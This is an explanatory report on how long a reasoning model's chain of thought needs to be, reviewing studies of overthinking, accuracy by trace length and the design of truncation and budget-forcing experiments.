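# How long a chain of thought needs to be: optimal reasoning length and the evidence from truncation experiments

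## Reasoning in text, and three meanings of "optimal length"

The optimal reasoning length of a language model is the amount of intermediate text it should write before answering a question. Researchers began to measure it in earnest once models started writing hundreds of words of working for simple sums that need only one line. Published work uses the term for three different quantities, which can differ severalfold on the same problem.

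### Tokens, traces and budgets

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Each new token takes another pass through the model's network, with all the text so far as input. Writing down an intermediate result can therefore help, because the model can use it in producing every later token. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. At first, people got models to write one by putting worked examples in the prompt or adding an instruction to go step by step.

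A *reasoning model* writes a chain of thought without being prompted to, because its developers trained it to do so by reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains the recipe that DeepSeek published with its model DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code. A program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes attempts like those that scored 1 more likely. The reward also depends on the format of the response, but not on the quality or length of the reasoning before the answer.

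An ordinary model prompted to produce a chain of thought tends to follow one approach to the end, while a reasoning model tries several, checks them and backtracks. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) shows the two kinds of output side by side. OpenAI made reasoning models popular in 2024 with o1 but hid the model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was visible, and since its release experimenters have mostly worked with R1 and other open models.

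A *trace* is the whole chain of thought that a model writes in one attempt at a problem. Models normally pick their tokens partly at random, so a second attempt gives a different trace, often of a quite different length. Some researchers measure length in tokens and others in *steps*, which are segments defined by a rule such as "cut at every paragraph break". These rules vary, so step counts from different papers are rarely comparable. A *thinking budget* is the largest number of reasoning tokens a model may write before it must answer. Software outside the model usually enforces the budget, because stating it in the prompt has little effect. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 struggled to keep to a budget stated in the prompt. When the budget runs out, the software ends the reasoning, and the model immediately gives a *forced answer* based on what it has written so far.

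Longer chains of thought cost more money and take more time. In *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote about 16,000 tokens per attempt on a mixed set of 498 mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Each token takes processor time and energy, and users of reasoning models routinely wait tens of seconds for the first word of an answer, according to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The effect on accuracy is harder to reason about, because longer reasoning can raise or lower it. Too small a budget stops a model before it reaches the answer, but a model that keeps reasoning can abandon a correct answer it already had. Developers now leave part of the choice of length to the user. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from July 2026, came with roughly five or six effort settings for each model size, by Raschka's count.

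### The early belief in longer reasoning

Before reasoning models existed, the evidence consistently linked more steps to better answers. The standard early result comes from *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2022). The study used GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI models of the time that needed worked examples in the prompt, and varied only those examples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems used throughout this literature, the usual hand-written examples averaged 3.4 steps. Replacing them with examples averaging 9.0 steps raised GPT-3's accuracy from 48.1% to 55.4%.

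They also controlled for the fact that a longer prompt holds more material. When they compared prompts with the same total number of steps, such as 24 examples of three steps and eight examples of nine steps (72 in each case), the number of steps per example made the most difference. In a second experiment, they sampled 50 chains of thought for each question. A majority vote among only the chains with the most steps beat a vote among all 50, though the gain on GSM8K was only 1.1 points for GPT-3 and 0.3 for Codex.

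Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, went further and lengthened the examples without adding any information. The extra steps reread the question, summarized the progress so far or checked the result. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose roughly in line with the number of steps, up to six added steps. When they shortened the examples by merging sentences, accuracy fell back to about the level of a prompt with no examples. Even telling the model that it "must think more steps" raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64.1% to 76.1%, although accuracy on three of the eight test sets did not change. Jin and colleagues also noticed that simpler tasks needed fewer steps. Late in 2024, *C3oT*, a paper on compressing chains of thought, noted that these two studies and a theoretical one by Merrill and Sabharwal had all found that longer reasoning helps.

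In these older experiments, a "long" solution had nine lines instead of three, and the models wrote no more than a short solution. People later took the results to show something the experiments never tested. They provide no evidence on whether a model that already writes 5,000 tokens would do better with 10,000.

### How "overthinking" got its name

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (December 2024) brought the word *overthinking* into the study of reasoning models. Chen, Xu and colleagues asked several models what 2 plus 3 is. Models in the style of o1 used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones, about twenty times as many, to reach the same answer. In one response, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview gave a correct solution in 39 tokens, then went on to produce 12 more, for a total of 901 tokens. These included a check by subtraction and versions in binary and Roman numerals.

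To measure this at scale, Chen and colleagues had another model split each response into solutions, meaning stretches of text that state an answer explicitly. Where a right answer appeared anywhere in a response, the first solution already had it in more than 92% of cases. They then defined an efficiency score,

$$E = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}, \qquad s_j = \frac{f_j}{L_j},$$

where $n$ is the number of problems, $L_j$ is the length in tokens of the response to problem $j$, and $f_j$ is how many of those tokens the model had written when it first reached a correct answer. A response with no correct answer in it gets $s_j = 0$. The 2-plus-3 response scores 39/901, or 4.3%. QwQ averaged 52.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems from high school, and only 41.9% on a set of elementary-school sums. The waste was worst where the problems were easiest.

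The score measures where an answer first appears in the text. The model might have been able to give that answer earlier if interrupted and asked, a possibility that truncation experiments later tested.

Chen and colleagues used "overthinking" to mean effort spent for almost no benefit. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) later used it for redundant reasoning that makes performance worse, which is a much stronger claim. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of overthinking, both of which involve continuing to reason after a correct answer is available. In *verbose overthinking*, the extra reasoning doesn't change the outcome, while in *harmful overthinking* it ends in a wrong answer.

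### Three quantities under one name

"Optimal length" has the same trouble, and worse.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, treat optimal length as a property of complete solutions. They had a model write 60 solutions to each question, as varied in length as possible, grouped them by number of steps and looked for the length with the highest average accuracy. Marjanović and colleagues did much the same with 50 traces for each problem from AIME, a hard American school competition. They sorted the traces into five bins by token count and called the best bin the "sweet spot". Both studies compare different complete attempts, without truncating any of them.

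Caldarella and colleagues also write "Optimal Length", and mean something inside a single trace. They cut the trace after every step, collect a forced answer at each cut, and take the first cut at which that answer is correct. Zhai and colleagues define the same point formally. A *prefix* is the part of a trace from its start up to a chosen cut. If a trace has steps $r_1,\dots,r_N$, and $\pi(r_{1:k},x)$ is the forced answer to problem $x$ after the first $k$ of them, the critical point is

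$$k^{*} = \min\{k : \pi(r_{1:k},x) = a^{*}\},$$

with $a^{*}$ the right answer. The two definitions part ways at the edges. Caldarella and colleagues start at $k=0$, with no reasoning at all, and include traces that end wrong; Zhai and colleagues start at one step and keep only traces that end right. Either way, finding the point takes the answer key, so no working system could stop there.

The remaining quantity is a token budget applied to a whole test. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, look for the smallest budget at which a model reaches 95% of its accuracy without a budget and stays at or above that level at every larger budget. For a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they report 256 tokens on both GSM8K and MATH-500. That was the smallest budget they tried, so the true figure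 could be lower. For MATH-500 it could also be much higher, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 256 to 4,096 tokens, which covers every budget in the experiment. On AIME problems they found no such budget, because 43.5% of traces were still unfinished at 10,000 tokens.

Even this last quantity depends on what happens when the budget runs out. On GSM8K, Marjanović and colleagues ended R1's reasoning at that point, supplied the opening words of an answer and allowed 16 more tokens. They could cut nearly half of the model's output, which averaged 1,388 tokens when unconstrained, without much loss. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, capped the entire response of Qwen3-8B on the same problems and did not force an answer, so a response cut off mid-solution usually counted as wrong. Accuracy rose from 51.55% at 256 tokens to 92.04% at 512 and 93.18% at 1,024, a curve that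 mostly reflects how long the model takes to finish writing. Oladri and colleagues also end the reasoning, but the only limit they describe on the answer that follows is the overall ceiling of 10,000 tokens. A model can keep working on the problem in its answer, which may account for some of the flatness they report.

An invented example shows how much the three optimal lengths can differ. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. The tempting mistake is to forget the overlap and answer 53. Suppose a model attempts the problem six times, and a researcher records the answer each attempt would give under five budgets. An attempt that finishes within one budget keeps its answer under all larger ones.

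| Trace | Full length (tokens) | Budget 100 | Budget 200 | Budget 400 | Budget 600 | Budget 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 33 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| B | 200 | 53 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| C | 400 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| D | 400 | 33 | 53 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| E | 800 | 33 | 53 | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| F | 800 | 33 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Right answers | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When the traces are grouped by full length, both 400-token traces are correct, compared with one of the two 200-token traces and one of the two 800-token traces. Wu and colleagues would therefore put the optimal length at 400 tokens. Caldarella and colleagues would put it at 100 tokens for trace C, because the forced answer is already correct at that point. By the same measure, the optimal length is 600 tokens for trace E and does not exist for traces A and F. In the third sense, the optimal length is a budget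 of 600 tokens, where accuracy over all six attempts stops rising.

Someone who confused these numbers might read that 400 tokens is optimal, set the budget there, and lose the correct answer from trace E, which needed 600 tokens. The 800-token traces do worse than the 400-token ones, but letting them run past 400 tokens gained one correct answer and lost none. They are long partly because the attempt was already going badly, and cutting them short would not fix that.

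The same thing happens in real data. Lorup cites earlier work in which the shorter of several traces for a problem were more often right. But when Lorup let 213 Qwen3.5-9B traces that had hit a 32K-token budget on hard problems continue to 80K, the model gained 32 right answers. Marjanović and colleagues likewise caution that their own sweet spot should not be read as evidence against giving models more room to reason.

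From here on, *best length* means the length at which complete traces are most often correct, for a given model and task. *Sufficient prefix* means the shortest prefix of one trace from which the forced answer is correct. For the point where accuracy stops rising, this report always gives a thinking budget and the test used to decide that accuracy has stopped rising.

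## Accuracy by length across complete answers

Of the optimal lengths, the best length is the easiest to estimate, because the experimenter lets every trace run to its natural end and then only has to compare accuracy between groups of shorter and longer traces. In most published curves, accuracy falls at the longest lengths, but how to interpret the fall depends heavily on which traces are in each group.

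### Curves that pool many problems

For each model, Zhai and colleagues took three traces for each of 150 MATH-500 problems, 450 in total, and sorted them into ten equal groups from shortest to longest. The results below are for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Length group | DeepSeek-R1: mean words | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | Qwen3-Thinking: mean words | Qwen3-Thinking: accuracy |
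|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 141 | 80.0% | 483 | 93.3% |
| 2 | 192 | 91.1% | 652 | 100.0% |
| 3 | 246 | 93.3% | 1,013 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 322 | 93.3% | 1,674 | 77.8% |
| 5 | 403 | 84.4% | 2,043 | 75.6% |
| 6 | 534 | 84.4% | 2,412 | 75.6% |
| 7 | 758 | 84.4% | 2,901 | 71.1% |
| 8 | 1,359 | 80.0% | 3,887 | 75.6% |
| 9 | 2,580 | 62.2% | 4,961 | 68.9% |
| 10 (longest) | 4,525 | 44.4% | 8,898 | 84.4% |

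DeepSeek-R1's accuracy falls almost 49 points from its peak to its longest traces. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output falls further, from 91.1% to 24.4%. Qwen3's accuracy drops 31 points from the second group to the ninth and then recovers, so Zhai and colleagues' description of its curve as "essentially flat" fits the two ends better than the middle. Each group holds only 45 traces, so an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and more after accounting for the three traces that share each problem. The recovery in the last group could be partly luck.

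Zhai and colleagues suggest that an unusually long trace from DeepSeek-R1 is a sign that the attempt is going badly, while Qwen3 writes at length whatever the problem. That may be right, but the token limit could also explain the contrast. The study reports a cap of 8,192 tokens for every trace. DeepSeek-R1's longest group averages 4,525 words, which in mathematical text could easily come close to the cap, so some of those traces may have been cut off before reaching an answer. Qwen3's longest group averages 8,898 words, more than fit in 8,192 tokens, so the cap evidently did not apply to it in the same way.

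Token caps can distort these curves substantially. *TrimR* (2025), a paper on compressing reasoning, includes length curves for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. On MATH500 and AIME problems, the model's accuracy falls from above 80–90% to 0% as its responses get longer. Some of the longest responses are loops in which the model repeats itself until it reaches the 32,000-token limit. A length group full of such loops will score close to zero, regardless of how length affects accuracy in traces that finish.

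Lorup reports traces that reached the token budget separately from those that finished. On competition mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B was right in all 42 traces that took 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, 91% of those that took 16,000 to 32,000, and 37% of the 124 that hit the 32,000-token budget and had to give a forced answer. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy is in that last group. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, accuracy also falls with length among finished traces, from 97% below 2,000 tokens to 72% above 16,000. On the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA, accuracy among finished traces rises with length, from 55% to 65%.

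Accuracy also rises and then falls with length outside mathematics. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale and then decide whether a document supports a claim. Accuracy was highest for medium-length rationales. The model accepted too many claims when its rationales were very short, often because a claim reused the document's wording, and rejected too many when they were very long. Rao and colleagues say that length is not the cause, since harder claims lead to longer rationales.

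### How hard problems bend the curve

That caution applies to every curve that pools different problems. The accuracy of traces of length $\ell$ is an average over the problems $q$ they come from:

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid \ell)=\sum_q \Pr(q\mid \ell)\,\Pr(\text{right}\mid q,\ell).$$

We want the second factor, which gives the effect of length on a particular problem. The first factor, the share of traces of length $\ell$ that come from problem $q$, also changes with length. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 95% of the time in about 500 tokens and a hard one 40% of the time in about 5,000, and that its long and short traces on each problem are equally accurate. The pooled curve still drops from 95% to 40%, because the longer traces come from the hard problem.

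Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, measured how strongly difficulty drives length. They sampled ten responses to each question in GSM8K and MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 is drawn from, using two 1.5-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR. On MATH, DeepScaleR's correct responses averaged 2,460 tokens and its incorrect ones 6,106. The extra length may cause the errors, or hard questions may cause both.

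To separate these possibilities, Su and colleagues looked only at questions that DeepScaleR answered correctly all ten times. DeepScaleR used an average of 1,691 tokens on those that R1-Distill also got right all ten times, and 2,833 on those that R1-Distill got wrong at least once. DeepScaleR therefore wrote about two-thirds more on the questions that were harder for R1-Distill, and mistakes cannot account for the extra length because DeepScaleR made none on either set.

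### Several traces of one problem

Comparing traces of the same problem avoids the confound. Su and colleagues ranked each question's ten responses from shortest to longest and averaged accuracy over all questions at each rank. Each rank contains one response to every question, so the mix of easy and hard questions is the same at every rank. R1-Distill was most accurate with its second-shortest response on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR was most accurate with its shortest response on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. For both models on both tests, the shortest response was correct on more than 60% of questions.

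Accuracy therefore peaks well towards the short end of each model's range of response lengths. However, the response limit was 8,000 tokens and wrong MATH responses averaged over 6,000, so a fair number probably reached the limit. Those responses automatically rank as the longest, and any that were cut off before giving an answer count as wrong. Ranking responses within each question doesn't correct for this.

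Marjanović and colleagues used a much higher limit of 32,000 tokens. To combine results across AIME problems, they rescaled each problem's trace lengths so that the shortest was 0 and the longest was 1, sorted the traces into bins on that scale, and averaged the accuracies over problems. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rises with length, peaks and then falls. They later found the same shape for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Unlike R1, gpt-oss-120b writes compactly and rarely reopens a question it has settled, so the curve is not just a product of R1's style. One weakness of the rescaling is that a single unusually long trace sets the top of a problem's scale and can leave the longest bin nearly empty.

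They also asked DeepSeek-R1 to multiply pairs of whole numbers, which let them set the difficulty directly. The model succeeded at every trace length when each number had up to six digits, and almost always failed when they had more than twelve. Accuracy rose and then fell as traces got longer only for numbers with seven to eleven digits. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) likewise found that length mattered mainly on questions a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Wu and colleagues also found that accuracy rises and then falls with length, and that the peak moves with the size of the model.

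The simplest way to compare lengths within a problem is to pair a right trace with a wrong one and check which is shorter. If length were unrelated to correctness, the shorter trace would be right half the time. Lorup did this with three Qwen3.5-9B traces for each of about 1,270 hard problems and found 387 such pairs, from 196 problems. The shorter trace was right in 60% of them, with a 95% interval of 54% to 65%. On an easier set of problems, the figure for the same model was 54%, with an interval that includes 50%. For a version of the model that Lorup had trained to write less, it was 60%.

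The link between shorter traces and correct answers remains after controlling for difficulty, but it is much weaker than the pooled curves suggest. When traces for the same problem differ in correctness, the shorter one is right only 60% of the time, and for most problems all three traces are right or all three are wrong. A token cap may also have inflated the 60% figure, because 128 of the roughly 3,800 traces behind it were still unfinished at 64,000 tokens, and those were probably wrong more often than most.

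### Picking the shortest of twenty

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for short traces in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*. They sampled 20 responses per question from four open reasoning models and excluded any that had not finished within 32,768 tokens, so answers cut off at the token limit cannot explain the results. They compared the accuracy of the shortest response to each question, the longest, and one picked at random. The figures below are averages over three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, with mean reasoning tokens in brackets.

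| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B (Nvidia) | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| R1-670B | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

The accuracy gap between the shortest and longest traces reaches 34.5 points. This is much wider than Lorup's pairs would suggest, partly because it compares the extremes of twenty traces. Hassid and colleagues stress the advantage of the shortest trace, but their results show the disadvantage of the longest more consistently. With a fourth test, of graduate-level science questions, they have 16 combinations of model and test. The longest trace was less accurate than a random one in all 16, while the shortest was more accurate than a random one in 12. In one of the other four,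 QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME, the shortest was more than five points worse.

Hard problems still take more than a few words to solve. Hassid and colleagues divided the questions into three groups by how often each model solved them, and the models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest group as on the easiest. But in the mathematics tests, right answers were shorter on average than wrong ones within every group that had both. For R1-32B on the middle group, right answers averaged 10,900 tokens and wrong ones 17,300.

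They also counted words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. In mathematics, R1-32B used an average of 95 such words in its right answers and 352 in its wrong ones. Longer traces have more room for these words, but right answers generally still had fewer among traces of similar length, except for R1-670B on mathematics. This suggests that in most of the long, wrong traces the model kept starting again.

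Hassid and colleagues turned the finding into a practical method. They start $k$ attempts at a question in parallel, stop all of them as soon as the first $m$ have finished, and take a majority vote among those $m$ answers. With $m=1$, this sometimes matched an ordinary majority vote over all $k$ attempts while using up to 40% fewer reasoning tokens. With $m=3$, it beat the ordinary vote at every compute budget they tried, while taking up to 33% less time. Unlike the search for a sufficient prefix, the method needs no answer key.

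### The same plan in more or fewer words

One reasoning trace may be longer than another for the same problem because the model took a different route or because it used more words on the same route. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to isolate the effect of the number of words. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and looked for pairs of traces that followed the same plan but in which one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers masked so that it could not simply compare results. A second, stronger model then rechecked the pairs that mattered most.

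For the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in thinking mode, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. Among pairs with the same plan, the correlation nearly disappeared. The shared plan may account for only part of that change, because pairing traces of the same question would by itself remove the effect of hard questions. When Wang and Reid pooled 13 reasoning models trained independently of DeepSeek's R1-Distill series, the longer trace was 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500, with an interval from −1.0 to 0.

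The longer trace did help some models. The R1-Distill models gained 1.9 points from it on MATH-500, and the 8-billion-parameter one gained 4.6 on GSM8K. Other models built from the same base with the same recipe showed no such gain, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to a quirk of those particular models. Some models that do not reason by default also gained on GSM8K, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points. On MATH-500, the result for such models depended on the judge. The longer trace scored 0.4 points higher with one judge and 2.4 points lower with the other.

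Wang and Reid then had a language model label the function of the extra text without telling it which trace was right. Checking distinguished the pairs in which the longer trace was right from those in which it was wrong, both for the R1-Distill models and for the independently trained ones, but restating and elaborating never did. Wang and Reid conclude that the function of the extra tokens matters more than their number. That conclusion is fair, but requiring a shared plan excludes traces in which the model switched approaches, probably including many of the longest. The study shows that wordiness is mostly harmless, but it doesn't show whether a model should keep searching after a failed attempt.

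### Choosing a short trace and cutting a long one

Even a clean comparison of long and short traces on the same problem does not show that models would do better if their long traces were cut short, because nobody assigned the lengths. An early wrong turn can make a trace both long and wrong, just as a serious illness can cause both a long hospital stay and a bad outcome. In that case, cutting the trace short would not correct the wrong turn.

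Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why accuracy falls in the longest chains of thought. The model may start down a wrong path, keep trying and give up without ever finding the right approach. Cutting such a trace saves tokens but doesn't produce a correct answer. Or the model may find the right answer, wrongly reject it during checking and finish with another, which is harmful overthinking. Cutting the trace at the right moment would then keep the right answer. The two cases look the same on a plot of accuracy against length.

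In symbols, let $L$ be the length at which a trace ends by itself, and let $A(\ell)$ be 1 if the answer it gives at length $\ell$ is right and 0 if not. Studies of complete traces compare

$$E[A(L)\mid L\ \text{short}]\quad\text{with}\quad E[A(L)\mid L\ \text{long}],$$

while the effect of cutting long traces at some earlier point $\ell$ is

$$E[A(\ell)\mid L\ \text{long}]-E[A(L)\mid L\ \text{long}].$$

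For a long trace, $A(\ell)$ is the answer the model would have given if stopped at length $\ell$, and no study of complete traces measures this answer. The two comparisons can easily give opposite results, as they did for the 800-token traces in the counting example.

This does not undermine the voting method of Hassid and colleagues, which chooses among attempts that ended naturally. If shorter attempts are more often right, preferring them helps, whatever the reason. The same group also tested the effect of trace length in training data. They trained copies of one 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest, a random or the longest of ten traces for each of 1,000 questions. The copy trained on the shortest traces scored 57.9% on the mathematics tests, against 56.3% and 56.0% for the other two. That is a small gain on 90 problems, and the experiment tested what to train a model on, not when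 to stop its reasoning.

Wang and Reid had models rewrite a trace in a terse and a wordy version with the same reasoning, then hid the numbers and asked a model to complete the answer. The wordy version scored higher, typically by 1 to 4 points, in 25 of 32 combinations of model and test under at least one of their two methods of checking that the versions matched. Filler of the same length gave no such benefit. If anything, then, longer text did better when the content was held constant, although the rewrites were unlike what the models would have written unprompted.

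On Lorup's hard problems, the shorter of two disagreeing traces was more often right, but stopping Qwen3.5-9B early still lowered accuracy. The model solved 61.7% of the problems by 8,000 tokens, 67.6% by 16,000 and 73.2% by 32,000.

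## How a truncation experiment is built

A truncation experiment shows what answer a model would have given if its reasoning had stopped earlier, which studies of complete traces do not. The experimenter records a full trace, divides it into steps, keeps the part before a chosen cut and closes the reasoning there. The experimenter then uses a short cue to prompt the model for an answer, and scores that answer. Repeating this at many cuts gives a series of forced answers, which *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls an "answer trajectory". In that paper, the series runs from $A_0$, the answer with no reasoning, to $A_n$, the answer after the last step.

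Cutting a stored trace is a fair substitute for stopping the model live. A model writes from left to right, and its input contains no sign that a cut is coming, so the first 2,000 tokens of a long trace are what it would have written under a budget of 2,000. Lorup relies on this to get results for a 32K budget from traces recorded with a 64K one. Cutting stored traces also takes little compute, because the software can reuse its saved computations for the prefix. Each forced answer in Lorup's experiments required only about 48 new tokens.

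### Early answering and budget forcing

Truncation experiments began with Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who used them in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether a chain of thought influences the answer that follows it, not how long the chain needs to be. If the answer is already certain before the model writes its reasoning, the reasoning is *post hoc*, and there is less reason to trust it as an account of how the model reached the answer.

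"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (Lanham et al., 2023) tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 chains of thought per question. In the *early answering* test, the researchers cut each chain after every sentence, starting with an empty chain. At each cut, they asked the model for "the single, most likely answer" and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then counted how often the answer matched the one from the complete chain, whether or not the complete chain's answer was correct.

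To get one number per task, they plotted the matching rate $m(f)$ against the fraction $f$ of the chain that the model saw, and took the area over the curve:

$$\text{AOC} = 1-\int_0^1 m(f)\,df.$$

An AOC of 0 means that the model gives the same answer no matter how much of its chain it is given. AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, had the highest AOC, 0.44, and the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, the AOC was 0.02. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, had the second-highest AOC, 0.26, but the chain raised accuracy by only one point. So answers can depend on the reasoning without being much more accurate, and comparing forced answers with the model's final answer measures something different from comparing them with the correct answer.

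These chains averaged four sentences. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), published the same month, made the same cuts. Later reasoning models produce traces that run to thousands of tokens in a separate section that ends with a special marker, so an experimenter who cuts a trace has to end that section artificially.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) describes a simple way to control the length of a model's reasoning, called *budget forcing*. When the reasoning reaches a set limit, software inserts the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by the words "Final Answer:". If the model tries to stop too soon, the software suppresses the marker and writes "Wait" in its place. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

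Muennighoff and colleagues got modest results from lengthening the reasoning. Their model, s1-32B, improved from 50% to 57% on AIME 2024, which is two more problems out of 30, and then levelled off. Suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. They wanted to control how much computation a model spends, whereas truncation experiments use the shortening half of their method for measurement.

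### Where to cut

Cutting at steps requires a definition of a step. Caldarella and colleagues end a step at every line break. Zhai and colleagues split the trace at blank lines, then again before any sentence that opens with a word such as "So", "Wait" or "Alternatively", and finally merge pieces of fewer than 12 words into the preceding piece. Shorter steps locate the first right answer more precisely but require more forced answers. In traces with over 30 steps, Zhai and colleagues test only about 30 evenly spaced cuts, so they can place the first right answer up to a thirtieth of the trace too late.

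Other experiments cut each trace at fixed fractions of its length. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) keeps the first 75%, 50% or 25%. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) use the same fractions in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, which studies traces from code-writing and bug-fixing tasks. This method needs only three forced answers per trace, but three are too few to find where a right answer first appears. A fraction also can't be converted into a token budget until the model has finished, since half a trace could be 300 tokens or 10,000.

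Lorup instead forces an answer every 2,048 tokens. The cuts fall at the same positions in every trace, which makes it easy to plot accuracy against budget. The drawback is that the cuts are coarse, and traces shorter than 3,072 tokens get none.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, let the model's own uncertainty choose the cuts. When a model is about to write token $i$, it assigns a probability $\pi(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The entropy

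$$H_i=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$$

is low if one candidate has nearly all the probability and high if many candidates share it. Jiang and colleagues pick out the 5% of tokens in a trace with the highest entropy, and keep only the places where most tokens in a window of five qualify. Words like "maybe", "wait" and "check" are common there. The experimenters cut the trace at several of these places and discard the last one, two, three or four segments.

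A cut between segments tends to fall just before the model starts another check or changes direction, whereas a cut at token 2,048 may land in the middle of an equation. But the segments are large, and dropping only the last one removed 26.8% of the reasoning tokens. The method also needs the complete trace, as cutting at a fraction of the length does, because it counts back from the end.

### Closing the reasoning and getting an answer

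A truncation experiment gives the model a prefix of its reasoning, then an end-of-thinking marker, which is meant to prevent further reasoning, and then a cue to answer. Letting the model continue reasoning from the prefix would instead measure where the reasoning leads from that point. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) takes that approach, with a new continuation from every intermediate step.

Cues range from neutral to leading. Zhai and colleagues and Lorup both write "The final answer is" and open a LaTeX box, the notation these models usually use for answers, so that the next tokens have to be the answer. Caldarella and colleagues first add "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." *Your Models Have Thought Enough* uses a similar line, "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer." The model processes such a sentence as part of its own reasoning, although it may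 not yet have the answer or enough information to reach it.

Caldarella and colleagues tested whether the cue's wording matters by rerunning one model on one set of visual mathematics problems with a second cue. The ranking of problems by sufficient prefix stayed much the same, but changing the wording changed it more than changing the random seed did. Both cues state that the model has found the answer, so the test does not show how a neutral cue would affect the ranking.

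Accuracy after truncation can depend heavily on how much room the model has to write its answer. In *VERS* (2026), a model reasoned on 387 questions until its trial answer settled, which took a median of about 540 tokens, and then continued from the same text in several ways. When it kept reasoning as normal, it answered 53.2% of the questions correctly. Closing the reasoning and letting the model write out an answer lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while returning the settled answer unchanged lowered it by 13.7. Because the prefix was identical, the difference of almost ten points came from the chance to write out an answer. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) likewise reports that models can recover reasoning steps after a prompt has switched off their explicit thinking, and therefore predicts longer answers on harder problems.

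When the answer has no length limit, the true saving can therefore be smaller than the share of the trace removed. A tight limit may leave the model too little space to finish its work, even if it only has to add two numbers. Zhai and colleagues allow 64 tokens after the opened box. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) draws the clearest distinction between requesting an answer alone and forcing one. A model can ignore the instruction in the "requested" condition, so the "forced" condition starts the response with an opened box and allows at most 16 more tokens.

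Next comes the choice of how to read the answer. Lorup and Zhai and colleagues decode greedily, always taking the most probable next token. This gives the same answer every time, but it can make a model look as if it changed its mind when two answers were nearly tied throughout. On multiple-choice questions there is a better option. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) takes the model's scores $z_c$ for the four options and converts them to probabilities,

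$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}.$$

If an option's probability rises from 30% to 90% and it is the top choice throughout, the greedy answer stays the same, but these numbers show the change. The calculation needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't directly apply to problems where the answer could be any number or expression.

### The model or an outside reader

In most of these experiments, the model that wrote the trace also gives the forced answers. This is the right choice for measuring how early that model could have stopped. But a correct answer could then mean either that the prefix contained enough to settle the question or that the model solved the rest itself while answering.

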